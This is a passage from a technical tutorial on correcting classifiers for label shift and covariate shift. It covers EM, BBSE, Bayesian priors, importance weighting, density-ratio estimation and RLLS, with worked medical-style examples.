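| 90% | None | 0.057 | 0.026 | 1.6 points |
| 90% | Bias-corrected | 0.010 | 0.014 | 3.7 points |

In the target with 50% healthy eyes, EM did better than BBSE even without calibration, and calibration did not reduce EM's weight error. But calibration doubled the gain in accuracy, because the posterior correction uses the scores a second time to turn the weights into predictions. So calibration is worth doing even when BBSE estimates the weights used to correct the probabilities.

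### The gains on CIFAR-100

The reported gains are much larger with 100 classes. Under mild shift (α = 10, 10,000 target images), EM with bias correction raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 21 percentage points. The gain under mild shift on CIFAR-10 was 0.8 points.

A gain of 21 points is too large to come from the shift. The gain on the target is the sum over classes of q(y) times the change in that class's recall. If the uncorrected classifier is the most accurate rule for the source, the same sum with p(y) in place of q(y) can't be positive. Subtracting the two shows that

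gain ≤ sum over y of [q(y) − p(y)] × (change in recall of class y)

At α = 10, a typical class's share changes by about a quarter, for example from 1% to 1.25%, so the absolute differences between q(y) and p(y) add up to about 0.25. A gain of 0.21 would require recall to change by more than 80 percentage points in a typical class, rising in the classes that have become more common and falling in the others, and no correction with weights of about 0.75 to 1.25 changes recall that much.

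Two other results support this. The gain is 24 points at α = 0.1, 22 at α = 1 and 21 at α = 10, so it hardly depends on the strength of the shift. And at α = 10, the squared weight error of EM is 0.088, compared with about 0.099 for assuming no shift at all. EM had learned very little about the shift, yet accuracy rose by 21 points. For comparison, Sipka and colleagues gained 5.3 points on CIFAR-100 with the true proportions and a much stronger shift.

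Either the uncorrected network was far from the best rule for its own source population, or something was wrong with the baseline. Either way, only the difference of about 3 points between the strong and mild shifts is plausibly due to label shift. The weight errors under strong shift are more informative. At α = 0.1, assuming no shift would give an error of about 9, while EM's error was 0.12.

### One framework for both estimators

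Garg and colleagues asked why calibrated maximum likelihood does better than BBSE, and found that the two methods are closer than they look. Take any summary z of an input, such as the predicted class or the full list of scores. Under label shift, the distribution of z within each class is the same in both populations, so

q(z) = sum over y of p(z, y) w(y) for every value of z

An estimator needs a summary z and a way to make the two sides match. BBSE uses the predicted class as z and solves the equations. Maximum likelihood uses the full list of scores as z. It is equivalent to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the target's distribution of z and the mixture on the right. This equivalence requires the scores to be calibrated in the strict sense of the first section, which Garg and colleagues call canonical calibration.

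They prove that, with canonical calibration and an invertible soft confusion matrix, the estimate converges to the true weights as the target sample grows. The classifier does not need to output the true posterior of each input. The crude classifier with two scores gives patients at x = 0.1 and x = 3 the same score, 0.841, but it is calibrated, and its estimate was exactly right.

A confusion matrix can serve as a calibration method. In the running example, 74% of flagged source cases are positive, as are 5.7% of unflagged ones. Replacing each score with the rate for its group, 0.74 or 0.057, gives a calibrated classifier, and maximum likelihood applied to that classifier is nearly the same estimator as BBSE. But the replacement discards a lot of information, since patients with scores of 0.45 and 0.002 both get 0.057.

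In the example with two Gaussians, with 1,000 target inputs, half of them positive, and exact knowledge of the source, the standard error of the estimated positive share is 3.0 percentage points for BBSE and 2.1 for maximum likelihood. BBSE would need about twice as many target inputs to be equally precise. Much of this difference comes from the position of the classifier's threshold, since moving it to 0 would reduce BBSE's standard error to 2.3 points.

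Garg and colleagues checked the explanation by running maximum likelihood on scores calibrated with the confusion matrix. On the Gaussian data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, it performed about as well as BBSE, while maximum likelihood with bias-corrected scores had errors 2 to 10 times smaller than BBSE. The advantage therefore comes from the finer scores, not from maximizing the likelihood. In another test, they divided the true posteriors of the Gaussian data into bins and gave every input the average score of its bin. The error fell as the number of bins grew. With real data, too many bins would overfit the held-out examples.

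Their bound on the error has two parts, up to constants:

error in the weights ≤ (1/σ) × (1/√m + calibration error)

Here σ measures how well the scores separate the classes, much as in the BBSE bound. The first part shrinks as the target sample grows, but the second shrinks only with better calibration, which requires more labelled source examples or a more flexible method.

Maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong proportions even if the scores for each class are calibrated separately. Garg and colleagues construct a three-class example in which 70% of the inputs that get a score of 0.7 for a class belong to it, and likewise for every other score and class. But the three scores taken together are not calibrated. Inputs with scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, for instance, have true probabilities of 0, 0.8 and 0.2. When the true target proportions are 80%, 10% and 10%, maximum likelihood converges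 to 83.5%, 8.0% and 8.4%. More target data would not remove this error of 3.5 points, which may be acceptable for correcting a classifier but less so for estimating the prevalence of a disease.

### Many classes, and training data that someone selected

Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020), in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, were more sceptical. They pointed out that the original tests were small, covered only two classes and measured success by the error rate, which does not distinguish a score of 0.51 from one of 0.99 for the correct class. That difference matters to anyone who ranks documents or weighs costs. They ran EM on a large collection of texts with several learning methods and many amounts of shift, and evaluated the probabilities directly.

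EM improved the probabilities and the estimated proportions only when there were very few classes and the classifier was calibrated. With more classes or uncalibrated classifiers, EM converged more slowly, often failed to converge within 1,000 iterations, and made both worse. When EM converges, the average corrected score of each class equals its estimated proportion. Esuli and colleagues also show that this condition is necessary but not sufficient for the corrected scores to be calibrated on the target.

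EM can converge slowly even though the likelihood has been proved to have a single peak, because it moves the proportions only as far as the scores distinguish the classes. If every input had the same scores, the average of the corrected scores would equal the current guess, and EM would never leave its starting point. Datasets with many similar classes come close to this. A faster optimiser would reach the peak sooner, but when the likelihood is nearly flat, the peak may be far from the true proportions. The weight errors on CIFAR-100 under mild shift, where EM hardly improved on assuming no shift, support Esuli and colleagues on this point. The strong results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were obtained with only ten classes and accurate networks.

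EM can also fail in a way that calibration can't fix. Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022), in *Active learning and the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm*, studied classifiers trained by active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which documents people should label next. EM did not improve the probabilities, and they attribute this to the choice of documents, not the size of the shift. Saerens and colleagues assumed that selection for the training set depends only on class. Active learning chooses documents by their scores, which also depend on the input, so the training examples of a class no longer resemble those in the target.

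### Adding prior knowledge about the proportions

With many classes and few inputs per class, maximum likelihood gives noisy estimates. Bayesian methods add a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of proportions is before anyone looks at the target data. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which in effect adds imaginary cases to the sample.

Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues, in *Label Shift Estimation for Class-Imbalance Problem*, add the same number of imaginary cases, c, to each of the k classes. This changes only the averaging step of EM:

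new q(y) = r × (average corrected score of class y) + (1 − r)/k, where r = m/(m + kc)

With six patients and two imaginary cases per class, r is 0.6, so the first step gives 0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 36% instead of 27%. As m grows, r approaches 1 and the method becomes ordinary maximum likelihood. Ye and colleagues prove that the objective has a unique optimum. They set r automatically with a rule of thumb based on how uneven the source proportions are and how far the first estimate is from them. They also draw 5,000 samples of plausible proportions and average the corrected predictions over them. This gives almost the same accuracy and shows how uncertain the estimate is.

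They tested this with classifiers trained on ImageNet-LT, which has 1,000 classes, a few of which have most of the images. When the rarest classes became the most common in the target, by a factor of up to 25, accuracy rose from 26.6% uncorrected to 37.9% with soft BBSE, 39.3% with maximum likelihood and 42.5% with the prior. When the common classes stayed common, by the same factor, every correction lowered accuracy, from 62.6% to 61.0% with BBSE, 58.5% with maximum likelihood and 60.3% with the prior. A prior centred on equal proportions does well when the target is more even than the source, or reversed, but someone who expects a target like the source would do better to centre the prior on the source proportions.

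*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, 2022) used Bayesian analysis to estimate label shift before Ye and colleagues, who believed that no earlier work had done so. It added a Dirichlet prior to EM to cope with the large number of classes that results from combining each class with other attributes of the input. Amos Storkey discussed shifts in class proportions in a 2009 chapter, but Ye and colleagues group that work with methods that need an explicit model of the inputs within each class, which is impractical for images. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) showed that adjusted count and BBSE approximate inference in a single Bayesian model. Sampling from that model gave estimates competitive with the established ones, and sometimes better, and it also yields a range of plausible proportions.

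### Updating the proportions one input at a time

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* replaces EM's repeated averaging with counting. It starts with the target inputs the network is most confident about and counts their predicted classes. The size of this group depends on the lowest recall of any class on the validation set, so if that recall is 80%, the group is the most confident 80%. The method then goes through the remaining inputs from most to least confident, correcting the prediction for each with the proportions counted so far and adding its most probable class to the count. Finally, it corrects the predictions for all the inputs with the resulting proportions and counts once more.

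The method uses only the most probable class at each step, so it tolerates somewhat worse calibration than EM. The table shows squared weight errors on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 validation images.

| Shift | Calibration | RLLS | EM | Incremental update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (α = 0.1) | None | 0.0053 | 0.0141 | 0.0126 |
| Strong (α = 0.1) | Bias-corrected temperature | 0.0047 | 0.0032 | 0.0021 |
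| Strong (α = 0.1) | Vector scaling | 0.0041 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
| Mild (α = 10) | Bias-corrected temperature | 0.0014 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |

The new method beat EM in most settings, and by the largest factor under mild shift. Without calibration, it was still far worse than RLLS under strong shift.

The method's final count brings back the bias of classify and count. In the two-Gaussian example with 10% positives in the target, suppose the method has found the correct 10%. The best cut-off for that share is 1.10, which flags 46% of the positives and 1.8% of the negatives, so the final count returns 6.2%. This error persists even with perfectly calibrated scores and unlimited data, whereas EM would converge to 10%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the networks make few mistakes, the bias is small and the lower noise of counting outweighs it. For diseases with overlapping symptoms, EM with bias-corrected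 scores is the safer choice.

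## Retraining on an importance-weighted loss

The posterior correction adjusts the output of a trained classifier. Developers who still have the labelled source data can instead train a new classifier for the target population, giving more weight to the kinds of source examples that are more common in that population. Weighting can also help under covariate shift, where the posterior correction does not apply.

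### Why weighting works

Let ℓ(x,y) be the loss of a classifier on an input x of class y. It could be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, or −log of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Training looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss on the labelled examples, which come from the source. The developers want the lowest average loss on the target, which is

sum over x and y of q(x,y) ℓ(x,y)

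Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x,y) changes nothing:

sum over x and y of p(x,y) × [q(x,y)/p(x,y)] × ℓ(x,y)

This is an average over the source, with each example's loss multiplied by q(x,y)/p(x,y). The average target loss therefore equals a weighted average source loss, which the developers can estimate from their n labelled examples:

(1/n) × sum over examples i of [q(x_i,y_i)/p(x_i,y_i)] ℓ(x_i,y_i)

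The only condition is the support condition from the first section, because reweighting cannot account for a combination of input and class that never occurs in the source.

The weight depends on both x and y, and nobody can compute it without target labels unless an assumption simplifies it. Under label shift, as University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 3* (2024) shows, the distributions within each class cancel:

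q(x,y)/p(x,y) = [q(x|y) q(y)] / [p(x|y) p(y)] = q(y)/p(y) = w(y)

Under covariate shift, q(y|x) = p(y|x), so

q(x,y)/p(x,y) = [q(y|x) q(x)] / [p(y|x) p(x)] = q(x)/p(x)

In the coughing-town example, the 800 ill coughers among 10,000 source people have a total weight of 800 × 5 = 4,000 under label shift and 800 × 1.92 ≈ 1,538 under covariate shift. Weighting the other three groups in the same way reproduces the two target columns of the first section's table.

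The identity holds for any kind of shift. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, estimate the full weight q(x,y)/p(x,y) without assuming a type of shift. This requires some information about the target classes, which they get from two small sets of target inputs with known, different shares of positives.

### Retraining compared with the posterior correction

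Under label shift, developers can retrain with the weights w(y) or multiply the old classifier's probabilities by them. If the model can represent the true probabilities, both methods estimate the same classifier. Logistic regression can represent them in the two-Gaussian example. Correcting the probabilities changes its log odds from 2x − 2.20 to 2x, and retraining with weights of 5 and 0.56 also gives 2x.

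The methods differ when the model is too simple. Suppose that in the coughing town some coughs are severe:

| | Severe cough | Mild cough | No cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ill | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Share of the well | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Probability of illness, source (10% ill) | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Probability of illness, target (50% ill) | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

Suppose also that the classifier can use only one yes-or-no question, chosen to minimize mistakes. On the source, "Is the cough severe?" leads to 78 mistakes per 1,000 people. "Is there any cough?" leads to 100, because most people with a cough are well, so the classifier does best by labeling everyone "well". Training therefore picks the question about severity.

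The posterior correction does not change the question the classifier uses, which is whether a person has a severe cough. It raises the probability of illness to 0.95 for people with a severe cough and to 0.38 for everyone else, so the classifier still labels mild coughers healthy, although 69% of them are now ill. Its accuracy on the target is 69%. Retraining with weights compares that question again with whether a person has any cough. The severity question gives 310 weighted mistakes per 1,000 and the other gives 200, so the new classifier uses any cough and is right 80% of the time. Rescaling the old scores could not achieve this, because the old classifier gives mild coughers and non-coughers the same score.

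A classifier that distinguished all three levels of cough would gain nothing from retraining. For such a model, the posterior correction is more convenient because it takes one line of arithmetic per input and a clinic can apply it without seeing the classifier's training data. Retraining must be repeated whenever the class proportions change, but it doesn't depend on the old classifier's calibration unless the estimate of w(y) does. Developers should use only one of the two methods, because applying both would count the shift twice.

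### A straight line fitted to a curve

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied models with a fixed set of parameters fitted by maximum likelihood. In large samples, weighting helps such a model under covariate shift if it is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true p(y|x). If some setting does, weighting only adds variance.

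Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof of the second half. For any single input x, the true parameters minimize the expected value of −log probability, so they also minimize its average over any distribution of inputs. Unweighted training averages over source inputs and weighted training over target inputs. The true parameters therefore minimize both averages.

A misspecified model cannot match the true function at every input, so the best fit depends on which inputs are common. For example, suppose we predict y = x² with a straight line fitted by least squares. If source inputs follow N(0,1) and target inputs follow N(1,1), the importance weight is q(x)/p(x) = exp(x − ½), so a source example at x = 2 gets a weight of 4.5 and one at x = −1 gets 0.22.

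| | Best line | Mean squared error on the source | Mean squared error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | y = 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Weighted | y = 2x | 7 | 2 |

The source inputs are symmetric around the bottom of the curve, so the best line for them is flat. Most target inputs lie on the rising side, where the best line slopes upward. More source data would not help the unweighted fit, which converges to the flat line and an error of 7. Weighting makes the line fit the source worse, which is acceptable because the line is meant for the target.

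If the true relationship had been a straight line, both fits would have converged to it. Comparing the two fits can therefore reveal a misspecified model without target labels. If covariate shift holds and the weighted and unweighted fits differ by more than sampling noise, the model is misspecified, and the weighted fit is more reliable in large samples.

### What the weights cost

Weighting makes a few examples count for a lot, which leaves the result more exposed to chance. The usual summary is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would carry about as much information:

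effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With n source examples, the effective sample size is close to n divided by the source average of the squared weight, because the weights average 1. In the running example that average is 0.1 × 5² + 0.9 × 0.56² = 2.78, so the effective sample size is 1/2.78 = 36% of the actual size, or 360 for 1,000 labelled cases. The reduction is large because positives get half the weight in the target's average loss, and the developers have only 100 of them. If individual losses have variance s², the estimate has variance s² × (0.25/100 + 0.25/900), which is s²/360.

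Under label shift, the average squared weight is the sum over classes of q(y)²/p(y), and dividing the sample size by it gives the effective sample size. Moving from a balanced source to a target with 10% positives reduces the effective sample size to 61% of the actual size. If pneumonia rises from 0.1% of patients to 10%, the figure is 9%. For the covariate shift in the coughing town, where the weights are 1.92 and 0.68, it is 77%.

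The line example shows the same loss of precision in a fitted model. Its average squared weight is e = 2.72, so the effective sample size is 37% of n. If the truth is a straight line plus noise of variance 1, the large-sample formulas give an extra squared error on the target of 3/n for the unweighted fit and 8.2/n for the weighted fit. The weighted fit's extra error is exactly e times as large, the same increase as from discarding 63% of the data.

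Most real models are slightly wrong, so developers have to trade bias against variance. Suppose the true function is x + 0.1x², which is nearly a line, and the noise is the same as before. The unweighted fit then has an extra error of 0.05 on the target that more data doesn't remove. The weighted fit avoids this error but has higher variance, and by the same formulas it becomes the better choice at roughly 130 source examples. With 50 examples, the unweighted fit is better.

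Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, base their error guarantees on the same quantity. They give simple cases in which weighting fails, then prove bounds for weights with an upper limit and, under the weaker condition that the average squared weight V² is finite, for weights without one. The logarithm of V² is the Rényi divergence of order 2, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For a model with D parameters, their bound on the extra error shrinks like the square root of V²D/n. Since the effective sample size is n/V², this is the ordinary bound with the effective sample size in place of n.

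Whether the average squared weight is finite matters more than whether the weights are bounded. If the target is N(0, 1) and the source is N(0, 0.9), the weights grow without limit far from zero, but such inputs are rare enough that the average squared weight is 1.006 and weighting barely reduces the effective sample size. If the target's variance is at least twice the source's, the average is infinite. New examples with enormous weights then keep appearing as the sample grows, and the weighted loss converges very slowly.

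### When theory recommends weighting

Shimodaira's result concerns very large samples, and for models with a fixed set of parameters it compares only weighted versions of maximum likelihood with one another. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extends it in both respects. If the model contains the truth, unweighted maximum likelihood on the source achieves the best worst-case error of any method, up to a constant factor, once the sample is large enough. This holds even if the weights have no upper limit. If the model does not contain the truth, unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer while the weighted version converges to the right one. Ge and colleagues also constructed a case in which no method improves on the weighted version by more than a constant factor.

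The result for flexible models, which can fit almost any smooth function, depends on how the developers control that flexibility. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, studied kernel ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus λ times a measure of how rough the fitted function is. They assumed that the method can represent the true function and that q(x)/p(x) never exceeds a limit B.

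Under these assumptions the unweighted method is as good as any, apart from logarithmic factors. The average error over target inputs is at most B times the average error over source inputs, so a fit that is accurate enough on the source is also accurate on the target. The developers need to know only B, which they use to choose the penalty λ. A larger B requires a smaller λ, because smoothing does the most harm where source data are sparse, and such inputs may be common in the target. In one of the cases that Ma and colleagues analyse, the best λ is proportional to B to the power −1/3, so it is half as large when B is 8 as when B is 1.

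Another standard way to control flexibility is to choose the best fit among functions no rougher than the truth, instead of adding a penalty. Without covariate shift, this works as well as the penalty, but Ma and colleagues constructed shifts under which it does much worse. If B grows with the sample size n like n to the power 2/3, the error of the constrained fit need not shrink at all. The error of the penalised fit does shrink, but only like n to the power −2/9, so halving it takes about 23 times as much data.

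This seems to conflict with Ge and colleagues' finding that plain maximum likelihood is enough, but their finding is for models with a fixed number of parameters, where a large enough sample determines every parameter. Ma and colleagues consider function classes so rich that some aspect of the function remains undetermined however large the sample is.

When the weights are unbounded but V² is finite, Ma and colleagues do use them, but cap the largest ones. The resulting error depends on V²/n, so the effective sample size again takes the place of n.

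Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, covered the remaining case, flexible models that are still misspecified. For example, a class of smooth functions does not contain a risk that jumps at a legal age limit. They proved that kernel ridge regression with any set of weights converges to the best approximation in the class for the population those weights describe. If the class contains the truth, that approximation is the truth for every population, so the best weights are those that give the lowest variance, which may well be equal ones. If it doesn't, only the correct weights lead to the best approximation for the target. They also extend the analysis to two-class classification, and Feng, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*, prove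 convergence rates for a range of losses, including the common classification ones.

The remaining disagreement is about how often models are misspecified in practice. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models have so many parameters that they can nearly represent the true relationship between inputs and labels. Gogolashvili and colleagues accept that more parameters make a model more robust to covariate shift, but think misspecification is still common. I expect Gogolashvili and colleagues are right about a logistic regression on a handful of clinical measurements, and weighting is worth trying there if the effective sample size allows it. A separate problem is that weighting can lose its effect on deep networks that fit every training example.

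Weights can also be used to estimate performance on the target, as Flores and colleagues do under label shift, and this use doesn't depend on whether the model is misspecified. Hou and Xia (2026) point out in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* that weighting may be unnecessary for finding the best predictor but is generally necessary for an unbiased estimate of its loss on the target. A developer who uses unweighted cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out source examples, will get the wrong error rate for the target and may choose the wrong model. Importance-weighted cross-validation, described in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), corrects this by multiplying each held-out loss by its weight. Hou and Xia note that this estimate can be unstable.

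### Estimating q(x)/p(x) from two unlabelled samples

The previous two sections explained how to estimate the class weights used to correct for label shift. Correcting for covariate shift requires a weight for every source example, which means estimating the density ratio q(x)/p(x). The developers have n source inputs, whose labels aren't used at this stage, and m target inputs. The common methods estimate the ratio directly, because estimating p(x) and q(x) separately and dividing turns small errors in p(x) into large errors in the ratio wherever p(x) is close to zero.

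Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the source sample resemble the target sample. If coughing is the only input, matching the cough rate is enough. A weight of 1.92 for the 26% who cough and 0.68 for the rest gives a weighted cough rate of 50%, as in the target. For richer inputs, the method uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and in effect matches the averages of very many features at once. It gives weights only for the source examples in the sample, with no formula for new inputs.

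Two other methods fit a formula r(x) for the ratio, usually a weighted sum of kernels centred on some of the target inputs. The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) treats r(x) p(x) as a model of the target distribution. It chooses r to maximise

(1/m) × sum over target inputs of log r(x)

subject to r averaging 1 over the source inputs, which makes r(x) p(x) a proper distribution. Unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF) instead minimises the average squared difference between r(x) and the true ratio over the source. The true ratio is unknown, but the weighting identity removes it: the source average of r(x) × q(x)/p(x) is the target average of r(x). Apart from a constant, the quantity to minimise is then

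½ × (source average of r(x)²) − (target average of r(x))

Both averages can be estimated from the samples. With a penalty on the coefficients, uLSIF requires solving only one system of linear equations, so it is fast.

The third approach needs only an ordinary classifier. Pool the two samples, label each input "source" or "target", and train a classifier to tell them apart. By Bayes' rule,

q(x)/p(x) = (n/m) × P(target|x) / P(source|x)

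Suppose the samples contain 1,000 source people, of whom 260 cough, and 2,000 target people, of whom 1,000 cough. The probability that a cougher comes from the target is 1,000/1,260 = 0.79, so the odds are 3.85. Multiplying by n/m = 1,000/2,000 = 0.5 gives the correct weight, 1.92. The factor n/m removes the effect of the sample sizes, just as the posterior correction removes the effect of the class proportions. Like maximum likelihood, this method needs calibrated probabilities, because an overconfident classifier produces weights that are too extreme.

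### Many features and unbounded ratios

All these methods get worse as the number of features grows, and knowing the exact ratio would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the inputs have d independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the target's mean is half a standard deviation higher for each. The average squared weight is then exp(d/4).

| Features | Average squared weight | Effective share of the sample |
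|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 78% |
| 4 | 2.7 | 37% |
| 10 | 12 | 8% |
| 20 | 148 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 268,000 | 0.0004% |

With 50 features, a million labelled examples have an effective sample size of about four. The shift in each feature is modest, but together the shifts separate the populations almost completely, so a classifier could distinguish source from target with an AUC of 0.99. Under label shift, the weights depend only on the class, so adding features doesn't reduce the effective sample size. In the running example, the average squared weight is 2.78 whether the input is one blood test or an X-ray with thousands of pixels. This is a large part of why weighting for label shift is practical with images.

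Estimating the ratio adds further errors. With many features, few source inputs lie close to any target input, so kernel methods have few similar pairs from which to estimate the ratio. A flexible classifier may separate the two samples perfectly by chance, which gives every source example a weight close to zero. The estimate is also least reliable where the weights are large and affect the loss most, because source examples are scarce there. Some of the features that determine the ratio may be irrelevant to the class. If two hospitals print different logos on their X-rays, the ratio is zero or infinite for every image, even though the logo doesn't help a doctor diagnose pneumonia.

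Density ratios without an upper limit can be hard to estimate even with one feature. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the example of source inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a target with density −log x, which goes to infinity at zero. The average squared weight is only 2, so weighting with the true ratio would work reasonably well. But the functions that kernel methods normally fit are bounded, so they can't match the ratio near zero.

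Their solution is to estimate a different ratio first. They compare the target with a mixture of the two populations, in which a share α comes from the target:

φ(x) = q(x) / [α q(x) + (1 − α) p(x)]

This relative ratio can never exceed 1/α, so with α = ½ it stays between 0 and 2, and a kernel method can fit it. They then cap the estimate a little below 1/α and convert it back to the ordinary ratio, (1 − α)φ/(1 − αφ). The cap is essential because the conversion magnifies errors near the limit. With α = ½, a relative ratio of 1.98 corresponds to a weight of 99 and one of 1.99 to a weight of 199.

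Liu, Fan and colleagues proved that regression with these estimated weights converges at nearly the best possible rate for a range of problems. Earlier theory mostly assumed either that the ratio had an upper limit or that the developers knew it exactly. The guarantee requires slightly more than a finite V², and the number of unlabelled inputs must grow as a power of the number of labelled examples. A higher power extends the guarantee to more problems. In many applications, enough unlabelled inputs are easy to obtain because they are cheap to collect.

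Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift*, choose weights on the source examples that minimize the Wasserstein distance between the weighted source sample and the target sample, so they don't need to estimate a ratio function. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much mass moves and how far. Problems of this kind usually need heavy computation, but here the solution simply assigns each target input's whole share of the weight to the nearest source input.

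Suppose the source inputs are 0, 1 and 3 and the target inputs are 0.9, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.5. The first three target inputs are nearest to 1 and the last is nearest to 3, so the source examples get weights of 0, 2.25 and 0.75. Averaging the labels of the target inputs' nearest source neighbours then estimates an average over the target, such as the prevalence of a disease. Statisticians have long used this method to fill in missing survey answers.

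Lang and colleagues proved that the method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, without a model of either the weights or p(y|x). In some situations its variance is lower than that of the estimator that is efficient under standard theory. This is possible because standard theory covers only estimators that behave regularly under small changes in the distribution, and this one doesn't. They assume, among other things, that the average squared distance from a target input to its nearest source input shrinks faster than 1/n. For ordinary continuous inputs, this holds with one feature but fails with two, where the squared distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. So although the method doesn't require modeling the weights, it is still limited by the number of features.

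## Shrinking uncertain weights

Retraining without weights can leave a bias that more data doesn't remove. Full weights reduce the effective sample size, and the estimated weights can be far off if the developers have few target inputs. Shrinking the weights part of the way towards 1 reduces both the correction and the noise.

### Weights halfway to one

In the running example, the full weights are 5 for positives and 0.56 for negatives. Shrinking them halfway to 1 gives 3 and 0.78. These weights turn a source with 10% positives into a population with 30%, halfway between the source and the target. Shrinking the weights therefore corrects for a smaller shift. If the developers keep a fraction λ of the correction, the weights are 1 + λ(w(y) − 1), and they correct for class proportions of (1 − λ) p(y) + λ q(y).

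| λ | Weights (positive, negative) | Effective sample size | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 100% | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 2, 0.89 | 90% | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 3, 0.78 | 69% | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 4, 0.67 | 50% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 5, 0.56 | 36% | 0.84 |

The first half of the correction produces more than four fifths of the gain in accuracy, because accuracy changes little near the best cut-off, and causes less than half of the loss in effective sample size.

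These accuracies assume exact weights and unlimited labelled data. Now suppose that the developers know the classifier's error rates but must estimate the target's share of positives from a handful of unlabelled patients. They use the unpenalised confusion-matrix estimate and clip it to between 0 and 1. Averaged over all possible samples, the accuracy is:

| Target patients | No weights | Half-shrunk weights | Full weights |
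|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

With five patients, one more flagged patient raises the estimated share of positives by 45 points, and using the full weights does worse than using no weights. Shrinking the weights helps when there are fewer than about 20 patients. The shift here is large, which favours weighting. If the class proportions had not changed, estimated weights could only lower the accuracy.

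### How RLLS works

Regularised learning under label shift (RLLS), the method of Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, applies shrinkage both when estimating the weights and when using them. It writes the weights as w = 1 + θ, so θ is zero for every class if there is no shift. In the running example, θ is 4 for positives and −0.44 for negatives, and its length ‖θ‖, the square root of the sum of squares, is 4.0.

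The confusion-matrix equation μ = Cw then becomes

Cθ = b

where b is the change in the frequency of each predicted class between source and target. The classifier flags 6.2% of the source and 23.9% of the target, so b is 0.177 for "flagged" and −0.177 for "not flagged". RLLS doesn't solve this equation exactly. It chooses the θ that minimises

‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖

The first term measures how poorly θ fits the change in predictions, and the second penalises large shifts. In theory, Δ should be an upper limit on the error in the estimated confusion matrix. Most penalties of this kind square the length, but Azizzadenesheli and colleagues avoided the square because it can shrink large shifts too much.

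Because the squares are left out, the penalised solution is exactly the unpenalised one as long as Δ is below σ, the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. Above σ, the solution can shrink very fast. In the running example σ is 0.045, while the theoretical Δ for 1,000 labelled cases is about 0.1, which would give weights of about 1.1 and 0.8, almost no correction. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues got better estimates in practice with 1% of the theoretical value, and they suggest choosing the factor by cross-validation. At 1%, the penalty would change nothing in the running example, but it matters when the confusion matrix is nearly impossible to invert.

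RLLS then sets the weights to 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1, and trains a new classifier on the weighted loss. This training uses separate labelled examples from those used to estimate θ.

### The error bound and the switching rule

For losses between 0 and 1, the new classifier's average loss on the target exceeds that of the best available classifier by at most

(cost of a finite weighted sample) + (1 − λ)‖θ‖ + λε

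The first term depends on how flexible the model is and how uneven the true weights are. The other two come from using the wrong weights. The error in the weights is (1 − λ) times the true shift, which the developers chose not to correct, plus λ times the error in the estimated shift. With high probability the estimation error is at most ε, which apart from constants is

ε = (1/σ) × (‖θ‖ √(log k/n) + 1/√n + 1/√m)

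for k classes, n labelled source examples and m target inputs. Unlike the original bound for BBSE, this one requires no minimum sample size, and it is smaller by a factor of about k. Some of that improvement came from better mathematics and not from the penalty. *Importance Weight Estimation and Generalization in Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2020) analysed the estimation problem again and obtained a bound as tight as the one for the regularised estimator.

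If the label shift assumption fails slightly, the bound grows by 2(1 + λ) times a measure of how much the inputs within each class have changed. This term is twice as large with full weighting (λ = 1) as with no weighting (λ = 0).

The bound is a straight line in λ, so its lowest point is always at 0 or 1. Full weights are better when ε is smaller than ‖θ‖. Developers don't know ‖θ‖, so RLLS asks them for θ_max, the largest shift they want to guard against, and sets λ to 1 when

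m ≥ 1 / [θ_max² (σ − 1/√n)²]

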